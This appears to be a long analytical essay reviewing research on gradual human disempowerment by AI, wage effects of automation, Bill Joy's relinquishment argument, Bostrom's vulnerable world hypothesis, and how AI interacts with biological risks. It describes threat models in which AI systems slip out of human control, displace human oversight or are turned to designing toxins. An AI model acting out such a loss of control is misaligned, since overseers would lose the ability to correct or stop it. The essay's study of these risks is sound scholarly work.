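Hendrycks describes a world in which the character of nearly all advanced AI depends on the intentions of one laboratory's researchers, which he finds highly improbable. In this world, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple method for building human-level AI, sells it cheaply enough that nobody bothers to compete, and employs trustworthy researchers who want everyone to benefit. In reality, there are already many developers, their customers adapt the systems further, and a careful company controls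 only its own products. If its caution loses it customers, less careful companies will supply more of the world's AI. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, people will have even less influence over the result.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who relies on the good intentions of individual companies, but it does not rule out a solution through laws that bind all of them. If a court can fine a company more than its agents gain by cheating, honest agents become more profitable and selection favours them. Hendrycks accepts this and proposes regulation himself, along with work on the motives of AI systems. He also says that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggle altogether. His conclusion therefore holds only where the rules are too weak to restrain competition, which is more likely between rival armies than between companies subject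 to the same courts.

### How the economy, culture and the state depend on people

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that institutions need people to function. A government that doesn't feed its soldiers, for example, will soon lose its army. Once machines can do the work, governments and companies can neglect people with much less harm to themselves, even if elections and shops carry on as before. Nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people, so it is hard to tell how much of our welfare depends on that need.

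In the economy, people are both the workers and the customers. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply one, and because you have money, which you probably earned by doing something useful for other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this circle in stages:

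1. Firms replace workers because AI systems are cheaper, easy to copy and free of many of the rules and taxes that apply to employment.
2. People expect further automation and stop training for the work that machines may take, which makes the machines harder to do without.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income. Unless someone redistributes the proceeds, households have less to spend relative to everyone else, and producers pay less attention to what they want.
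4. Managers let AI systems choose investments and suppliers because the systems decide faster. A manager who insists on understanding each decision falls behind.
5. Strikes and boycotts stop working, since nobody needs the strikers and the boycotters buy very little.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them.

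Culture also depends on people, but more loosely. A harmful idea can spread, but one that ruins its followers tends to run out of them, which has roughly limited how destructive beliefs can become. AI systems can now write stories and recommend them, and many people already treat chatbots as friends, partly because other people have limited patience. If machines also start passing ideas to one another, an idea could spread even if it didn't benefit its human followers or had none.

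Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the posts entered the training data for later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, adopted a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through the public record. But Sydney spread mostly because people found it entertaining and shared it, so it is weak evidence for a culture that does not need people.

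The state is the most worrying case, because it has an army and a police force. Governments need taxpayers and recruits, which historically gave them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Their dependence on human police and soldiers also protects citizens, since a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, already depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies and used machines for policing would be in a similar position, and it could also detect a protest before it began. Parliament might still meet, but its members would rely on AI advisers to explain bills to them.

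### How losses in one area speed losses in the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can flow in either direction. Public opinion could force the state to regulate an economy that stopped serving people, but companies can also use their profits to shape policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. An AI company that grows rich by replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, and the weaker rules that result will let it replace more workers and grow richer still. The government may not resist very hard if it needs the company's taxes and fears falling behind another country.

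Attempts to repair one institution can also make people rely more on another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them instead, they need the state more just as it needs them less. If the state protects them from manipulative AI by policing what anyone may publish, it gains power over what they know.

The 2026 paper *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* places the main danger inside government offices. It argues that institutions come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it. A committee that takes a week to decide is a small nuisance when everything else takes a month, but a large one when everything else takes a minute. This would put oversight at risk too, since the people who check the machines are also slow.

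### Collapse or quiet decline

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, had already distinguished two routes to an AI disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Ord had defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which seems to exclude the second kind, although the final collapse might be sudden.

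Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise can design pathogens. Governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems need be fatal alone, but together they could be much more dangerous. For instance, a government that nobody trusts will struggle to contain an epidemic, especially if the power keeps failing. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up.

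She hopes this will reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about misinformation, surveillance and unemployment, since those harms could be early steps towards extinction. That is possible, but most social harms do not end in the collapse of civilisation, and anyone making this argument would need to say which of them might.

Kasirzadeh describes a society that weakens visibly before it breaks down, with warnings such as blackouts and mass unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues describe one that might have fast growth, little crime and excellent public services while its people lose control of it. This failure might look like success until people tried to change course, which makes the theory much harder to test while there is still time to act.

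### What a machine does to a wage

The economic stage of the argument depends on what happens to pay. One reason for optimism is that, historically, new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones, according to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Another is the principle of comparative advantage, which says that people can gain from trading even with someone who is better than they are at everything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. Highly skilled workers might be the best at every job in the economy, but they cannot work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so other people still have jobs. In the same way, AGI would leave jobs for people as long as machine time is limited.

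In an example with invented numbers, a machine can review ten contracts or write four lesson plans in an hour, while a person can review one contract or write one lesson plan. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to write one lesson plan, it could review two and a half contracts, whereas a person could review only one. The best arrangement is for people to write the lesson plans and the machine to review the contracts, so comparative advantage keeps the people in work.

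Competition from machines can limit what people earn. Suppose a school can get a lesson plan by paying a person for an hour or renting a machine for a quarter of an hour. If machine time costs $80 an hour, the machine's plan costs $20, and no school will keep paying a person more than that. The limit falls as machine time gets cheaper. A person who works forty hours a week and needs $200 a week for food, rent and other necessities must earn at least $5 an hour, and the limit drops below that once machine time costs less than $20 an hour.

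| Price of one machine-hour | Highest hourly wage | Pay for a 40-hour week | After $200 for necessities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | $800 | $600 left over |
| $20 | $5 | $200 | Nothing left over |
| $8 | $2 | $80 | $120 short |

Once a machine-hour costs less than $20, a full-time job no longer pays for the necessities. A faster machine would have the same effect as a cheaper one. If it could write sixteen lesson plans in an hour instead of four, the highest wage would be $5 an hour even with machine time at $80. Barnett (2025) warned of this outcome in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that everyone who wants a job will find one, or that the job will pay enough to live on.

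### Restrepo's model and its critics

The economist Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, worked out the long-run version of this view in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). He assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, and supplementary work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because machines would cost more than the workers.

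In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, total output approaches

*Y = A(Q + cH)*

Here *Q* is the amount of computing power, *A* is the value of one unit of it, *H* is the amount of human work, and *c* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work at the task where people save the most computing power. The wage is *Ac*. In the example above, *c* is a quarter of a machine-hour and *A* starts at $80, so the wage starts at $20. Labour's share of total income is *cH/(Q + cH)*, so it falls towards zero as computing power grows, even if the wage stays the same.

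Workers' share of income can fall sharply while their hourly wage stays the same. For example, a town might have 1,000 workers who each work forty hours a week and together do as much work as a machine does in 10,000 hours. If the town's machines also run for a total of 10,000 hours a week, the workers receive half of the town's income. If the machines run for 990,000 hours, the workers receive 1 per cent. At $80 a machine-hour, they earn $20 an hour in both cases.

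Restrepo goes further and argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If some of them moved to a place without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as before. In an efficient, competitive economy, this move could not increase total output, so those workers must already be contributing at least that much where they are, and wages match contributions. On this reasoning, wages could not fall below subsistence for everyone if people could support themselves by working before AGI.

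The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A farm also needs land, and farmers without machines might have to bid for it against companies that want to build data centres. Restrepo concedes that his proof then fails, although he thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labour. But tenants don't own the land they use, so they would not receive the income from it. His result also concerns only total wages, so lesson-plan writers could become destitute while some other group did very well.

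Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responded to Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*. They found the benefits to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and further automation could still make workers worse off. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The economists also fear that the owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not receive the value of what they produce. They expect the transition to be slow, since human labour may stay cheaper for many tasks for a long time.

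Restrepo thinks that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, even in a therapist. Thompson and colleagues are more hopeful for athletes. They doubt that computing power could make up for the lack of a human in sport, because spectators want to see human struggle and achievement. If they are right, athletes' pay could rise above the limit that machines put on everyone else's. But spectators will not pay to watch everybody, so most people would benefit only if customers also value human work in many other fields.

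Income from owning machines can make up for lost wages. When machine time costs $8 an hour and a full-time worker is $120 a week short, someone who owns fifteen machine-hours a week can close the gap by renting them out. Taxes could do the same for people who own nothing. The town's 990,000 machine-hours bring in $7.92 million a week at $8 each, and its 1,000 workers are short by a total of $120,000. A tax of about 1.5 per cent on that income would cover the shortfall. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns.

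### What employment figures can show

Economists can follow AI's effect on work through payroll records and surveys of firms. A study might find that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI were losing work faster than young people in other jobs. That would be useful evidence about replacement in work if the researchers had ruled out other causes, such as a downturn in the same industries. But it would not show whether people were losing control over decisions, because employment could collapse while they kept control, as in Moravec's future, or stay high while they lost it, as in Butler's.

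Surveys of how many firms use AI have a similar weakness, because they may count a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter the same as a bank that lets an AI system decide who gets a loan. Labour's stable share of American income shows that earlier machines did not make workers dispensable, but those machines could not do most of the workers' thinking.

To detect a loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money the systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch comes from human authors. These figures would be more informative than unemployment, but they could also mislead, because a decision would count as human even if the director who made it signs whatever her AI adviser recommends.

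### Whether voters can redistribute

If a small tax on machines could support everyone, voters would seem to have an easy choice. They far outnumber the owners of AI companies and would not need to understand the technology to vote for a pension, which Moravec expected them to do.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that voting may lose its influence. Governments have had to listen to taxpayers partly because they needed taxpayers' work and cooperation. If the state gets its money from machines and pays its citizens, it can threaten to stop the payments, and citizens have nothing comparable to withhold. People would still have the legal right to vote, but the government could ignore the result more easily.

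Votes may still protect people when the state no longer needs their work or taxes. Retired people in rich democracies live largely on transfers and are among the most powerful groups of voters. Norway has a large income from oil and is still a democracy, so a government with another source of money does not necessarily stop listening to its citizens. But Norway was democratic before it found oil, and its police and civil servants are human. Pensioners live among workers on whom the state depends. These cases show that good institutions can survive when a state depends less on its people, but not what would happen if it hardly depended on them at all.

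The timing of redistribution matters because people who can still strike are in a much better position to demand a share in the machines than people whose work is no longer needed. A legal claim to part of the machines' returns would also be harder to take away than a payment that each new government could reduce, though a powerful enough government could take away either.

Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. A generous pension prevents absolute disempowerment, but its recipients may have no more influence over the economy than a child has over the family finances. Voters might also insist that people make the important decisions. Their country would then be slower than countries that did not insist on this, which could be dangerous if those countries had stronger armies as a result.

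### Resistance, and the missing step to catastrophe

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published the most detailed critique of these scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026). He objects that the papers by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe people who mostly stand by while their society slides towards disaster. Both papers describe many feedback loops, all of which make matters worse. He argues that harm also provokes opposition, which can slow a technology down or change its direction.

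Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, who attacked textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers better, while the Chinese government tightly controls both AI and public debate. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they call it global and permanent.

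The "social singularity" of his title is a sudden break in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, rather than by the AI itself. If enough people believe that machines are about to make them powerless, they may vote, strike or riot in time to prevent it, making the prediction self-defeating. The expectation could also divide people who depend on AI companies, or have grown attached to AI companions, from people who want to shut the companies down.

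Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave out most of this. But he concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could leave the existing order stronger. His own examples are not very encouraging, since the Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting effect on the machines. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and suggest that AI-assisted police could stop it. That may be true late in the process. Resistance has a much better chance early on, while the police are human and companies still need their staff, but people also have less reason to rebel then, because the machines have mostly made their lives easier.

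National differences also matter less than they seem to. Even if Europe kept people in charge, it would have to trade with countries that had not, and perhaps defend itself against them. But a large region that prospered under human control would show other countries that there was an alternative. For Kulveit and colleagues to be right, either every major power must displace people or the powers that do must dominate the rest. They give reasons to fear this, mainly military and economic competition, but do not show that it is likely.

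People could also lose influence without dying out, a gap in the argument that Jedlička does not press. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a terrible disaster does not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why adaptation, rescue and survival would all fail. Kasirzadeh needs a similar explanation, since she holds that society could never recover from the collapse she describes.

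The usual explanation for gradual disempowerment is poverty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, traces a path from capable AI to displaced workers and then to people who cannot afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that people need a lot of land and energy, and that machines might outbid them for both. But the economy would be extremely rich, and feeding everyone might take a very small part of its output. People would starve only if the machines' owners refused to give up even that much, or if the machines were using the land for their own purposes. In either case, the state would also have to enforce their claims against a starving population. This is conceivable, especially if the police are also machines, but it requires a political catastrophe as well as an economic one, and cheap labour alone would not cause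 that.

A permanent loss of control needs fewer assumptions, and many people would consider it an existential disaster even if everyone lived comfortably. The loss could become permanent simply because people no longer had the skills to reverse it. A country that decided to put people back in charge of its banks, power stations and courts might have nobody who knew how to run them, after two generations in which nobody had a reason to learn.

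## One danger among several technologies

Both Hendrycks and Kulveit's group trace the danger to features specific to AI, whereas Joy traced it to features that intelligent robots share with engineered viruses and microscopic machines. If Joy was right, one of these other technologies could still destroy the world even if we solved the problem of AI.

### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy worried mainly about self-replication in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. A bomb explodes only once, but if a microscopic machine and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be more than a billion after thirty hours. Joy took his examples from Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised nanotechnology. Drexler described artificial "plants" that could crowd out real ones, and artificial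 bacteria that could eat almost anything and reduce the living world to dust within days.

Joy's argument about robots relied on Moravec, who had compared them to the northern mammals that entered South America when the Panama isthmus rose. Within a few thousand years, those mammals had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot companies would squeeze people out in the same way.

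Joy also thought that these technologies would require knowledge more than rare materials. Few people can get the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon, but a small group might one day design a plague on a computer. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, while governments had developed nuclear weapons mostly in their own laboratories. That makes the newer technologies much harder to restrict, because the same research may lead to a cancer drug or a weapon.

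Present-day AI fits this description only in part. Companies do develop it for profit, and software is easy to copy. But training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so it is more like enriching uranium than working in a small laboratory. Running a stolen or downloaded model takes far less equipment. Joy did not worry much about programs that spread through computer networks, because he thought they could at worst bring a network down. That was a mistake, because banks, hospitals and power stations now depend on such networks.

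Joy considered defences against each technology. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world, but Joy feared it might attack what it was supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks, and scientists would take an oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted people would resist the loss of privacy.

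His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which preceded the international convention of 1972. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and the convention still has no system of inspections. A weapon of doubtful military value is also easier to give up than a product that millions of people want to buy.

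### Whether society can apply the brakes

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that Joy had seen the technology clearly but left out how governments, courts, protesters and customers influence what happens to it. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable until consumers boycotted it and protesters challenged the companies' patents. Nuclear power had met similar resistance. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) noted that as late as 1974 experts had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the century ended with about 100.

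They also doubted that anything could copy itself without limit. An Australasian seaweed was spreading over the sea floor off France and California, but only because it had found a suitable habitat without predators. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them. Artificial replicators would be fragile at first and would depend on conditions that people controlled, so people could stop them by changing those conditions. This is a good argument against grey goo. Applied to AI, it means that people could switch off the data centres, but only if they were willing to lose everything else the data centres do.

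In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year, Joy answered this type of objection when he spoke to Walker, though he didn't name Brown and Duguid. His strongest point was that societies make collective decisions slowly, while technology, he thought, was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture. He also said that a defence against such technologies has to be perfect, because one failure is enough. He was less afraid of a James Bond villain than of an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw, since the police would have no reason to look for such a venture.

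The figure of a thousand is rhetorical, but the point about speed is sound. Opponents of modified crops had years to organise, whereas a contagious virus might spread around the world in weeks. But Joy was wrong that every defence must be perfect. If each person with a disease infects three others on average, measures that prevent just over two-thirds of infections will make the epidemic shrink. Perfection therefore matters much less for stopping a pathogen's spread than for preventing its release. The danger from AI is more like the release if people could not recover from a first failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares believe and more hopeful observers dispute.

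Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about most of the dangers but not about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that banning whole fields would drive them underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard would be to make replicators get their instructions from a central server, so that their makers could stop them by cutting off those instructions.

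Kurzweil found computer viruses reassuring because they do far less harm than computers do good. Most of these viruses kill nobody, and he expected people to respond much more vigorously to deadly self-replicating technologies. But antivirus companies learned from thousands of attacks that did limited harm. They might have been much less successful if the first serious virus had destroyed every computer.

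### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom developed a general theory of such dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thought this was mostly luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been discovered.

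Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but a few would, and no city would be safe. The bomb turned out to be difficult to build, but that was luck, since the scientists who discovered fission did not know in advance how hard it would be.

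The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have varied motives, and at least a few would cause great destruction if they could. Bostrom defined "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive either, so his hypothesis covers catastrophic as well as existential risks.

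He described four types of vulnerability:

- *Easy nukes (type 1).* A technology becomes so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation. This is close to what Joy feared.
- *Safe first strike (type 2a).* Powerful states can cause enormous destruction and have a strong incentive to do so, for example because whoever attacks first wins.
- *Worse global warming (type 2b).* Very many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating.
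- *Surprising strangelets (type 0).* A technology has a hidden danger that its users discover too late. Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a real accident of type 0, on a smaller scale. The bomb's designers thought that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. But it reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

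AI could fit any of the four types. A model that helps amateurs make weapons would be a type 1 vulnerability. If the first country to build superintelligence could disarm the rest, its rivals might attack before the system was ready, as in type 2a. Gradual disempowerment resembles type 2b, because each company that replaces its staff adds only a little to the total harm. A machine whose makers mistakenly believe they have aligned it would be type 0. The police might be unable to stop such a machine once it existed, so they would have to prevent people from building it.

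Bostrom's main remedies were much stronger global governance and preventive policing. In an extreme version of such policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and AI software would watch for anyone making a weapon. He acknowledged that a government could use this system to make its own tyranny permanent. The system would also supply the automated police that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Brown and Duguid had warned that exaggerated threats can lead to repressive responses. They cited the economist Thomas Malthus, whose predictions of overpopulation helped to justify harsh treatment of the English poor.

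Bostrom claimed only that nobody can be confident the urn contains no black ball. That is reasonable, but the urn makes invention seem more random than it is. Scientists can sometimes foresee what their research will produce, and some inventions make others less dangerous, as vaccines do for viruses.

### What became of the early lists

Self-replicating nanotechnology has come to almost nothing. Joy thought it quite likely that a breakthrough within twenty years would lead to "assemblers", machines that could copy themselves and build things molecule by molecule. Nobody has built one that could survive in the wild, and grey goo remains imaginary. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* lists stain-resistant trousers and better sun creams among the products that companies sold as nanotechnology.

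There were good reasons for doubt at the time. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000), who had been depressed for months by the thought of grey goo, pointed out that nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half-century since the mathematician John von Neumann described one. *The End of the World*, a computer scientist's reading list, recommends two sceptical articles from *Scientific American* in 2001. In one, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" made of atoms would be too fat to place other atoms precisely and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers. By 2004 he also argued that nanotechnology did not need free-roaming replicators, because small factories could do the same work more easily.

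The nearest thing to grey goo today comes from biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror bacteria", made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody can make them yet. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards making them, recommended that nobody try. This is the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil wanted, proposed before anyone had invested much money in the technology.

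Ozone loss was a real danger that governments dealt with. Chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans was destroying the layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, nine years before Leslie published his list, phased out the chemicals. In January 2023, a UN-backed scientific panel reported that the layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty succeeded partly because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were available, and neither is true of software.

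Engineered pathogens have become easier to make, but no one is known to have used one to kill large numbers of people. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA ordered by post. Another team later built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a similar way. Both cases support Joy's claim about knowledge. In the 1990s, however, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon, which suggests that practical skill matters too. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but experts still disagree about whether it came from an animal market or a laboratory accident.

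Of these technologies, machine intelligence has advanced the most. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball recalls that nanotechnology seemed more important at the end of the twentieth century because AI "didn't seem to be getting very far". Brown and Duguid reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid themselves thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning ability or common sense of a five-year-old. They were right about nanotechnology but wrong about language, since today's systems converse fluently. Robots, however, remain much clumsier than children. Joy forecast that intelligent robots could be possible by 2030, a date that has not yet arrived.

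These lists were a poor guide to which danger would develop first. Kurzweil expected engineered pathogens, then nanotechnology, then robots cleverer than people. Bostrom had ranked nanotechnology above superintelligence. Leslie did better by ranking computers well ahead of grey goo, though mostly for reasons other than machines replacing humans. Anyone who had divided a research budget by Joy's or Bostrom's ranking would have spent too much on nanotechnology.

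Humanity's survival so far does not show that the dangers were imaginary. If the lists had described a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 78 per cent chance of surviving the next twenty-five years. At one-tenth of that risk, the chance would have been almost 98 per cent, so survival is only slightly better evidence for the smaller risk. Nobody would have been left to record extinction. A warning can also fail as a prediction because people acted on it, as they did with ozone. The failure of nanotechnology is weak evidence about AI, because nanotechnologists never had a working assembler to improve, while AI companies already have systems that do useful work.

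### How AI changes the other dangers

AI can make biological weapons easier to build, a link that is lost when the two are listed as separate risks. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had set their drug-design software, which normally penalised toxic molecules, to seek them out instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more poisonous. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work, but the experiment shows that a small change may be enough to make a useful system dangerous.

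AI can also help with the practical work, such as by explaining why an experiment failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This uncertainty does not prove that a novice could succeed.

The same technology can strengthen defences. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that some of this software missed them. They then worked with the suppliers to improve it, and it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Even an imperfect check is useful, because a poisoner who does not know which orders will get through runs a considerable risk of arrest, though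 Joy would point to the remaining 3 per cent.

More capable AI might detect epidemics earlier, design vaccines in days or help governments verify arms treaties. Joy was sceptical of such hopes. Foresight's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes a later talk in which he said that more technology could not solve a problem with managing technology. This is too sweeping, since satellites made nuclear arms control much easier by letting each side count the other's missiles. But they helped only because both sides had already decided to limit their weapons.

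### Which technology should come first

Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that if advanced AI could prevent other disasters, it might be wise to build it before other dangerous technologies arrive. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence. But a superintelligence that came first and went well could help reduce the risks from nanotechnology, so humanity would have to face only the danger from superintelligence without that help.

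In his 2014 book, Bostrom added a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from the world being in a certain condition, and the total risk grows the longer that condition lasts. Nuclear war is an example, because every year with nuclear weapons is another year in which one could start. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. Waiting does not in itself increase a step risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to learn how to make the transition safely.

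Delaying superintelligence could make it safer but leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that building it now would carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction, that fifty years of research would reduce this to 10 per cent, and that success would end all other risks. Going ahead at once would then give humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. If the other dangers add up to 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of surviving both the fifty-year wait and the transition is about 81 per cent. It rises to about 86 per cent if they add up to 0.1 per cent a year, and falls to about 70 per cent if they add up to 0.5 per cent.

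The argument for haste therefore holds only if the other dangers are large and the benefits of delay are small. It also assumes that AI will reduce the other dangers as soon as it arrives. AI may increase them at first, because systems that can help design a virus may come long before any system that can protect everyone from one. People could also use the fifty years to reduce the stock of nuclear weapons or improve their defences against epidemics.

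Yudkowsky would reverse Bostrom's order. He wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and has suggested first using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment. This is also dangerous, because it would take decades and require much progress in genetics, one of the fields Joy feared. But more intelligent people would presumably care about human survival for the usual human reasons, and nobody can yet guarantee that a machine would.

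A more modest proposal is to choose an order within each field. Bostrom calls this "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, before governments allow AI systems that can act for weeks without supervision, they could pay for better vaccines and for AI that finds faults in software. Nobody would have to decide whether AI or biotechnology is more dangerous. But many protective technologies are also useful to attackers. A program that finds faults in a hospital's software helps the hospital only if its staff repair the faults before a criminal finds them.

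### AI in public and official lists

The best-known public comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation directed by Hendrycks, published in May 2023. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction is the only AI harm it mentions, so it does not cover unemployment or a peaceful loss of control. Extinction would include replacement in existence, but the signatories did not have to agree on how people would die or whether machines would remain. The statement also does not rank AI against pandemics and nuclear war, so both Yudkowsky and someone who worries mainly about AI-designed viruses could sign it.

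The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, has a much longer list. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it does not rank AI against other technologies. The experts divide the harms into three groups:

- *Malicious use:* crime that uses AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
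- *Malfunctions:* unreliable systems, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.
- *Systemic risks:* effects on the labour market, and harm to people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

The list therefore includes replacement in work and replacement in control, though under other names. The report mentions extinction only as the worst result that some experts fear from a loss of control, and it notes wide disagreement about how likely such a loss is. When it discusses human autonomy, it covers people who rely too much on AI advice or companionship, a much smaller matter than the disempowerment of a whole society.

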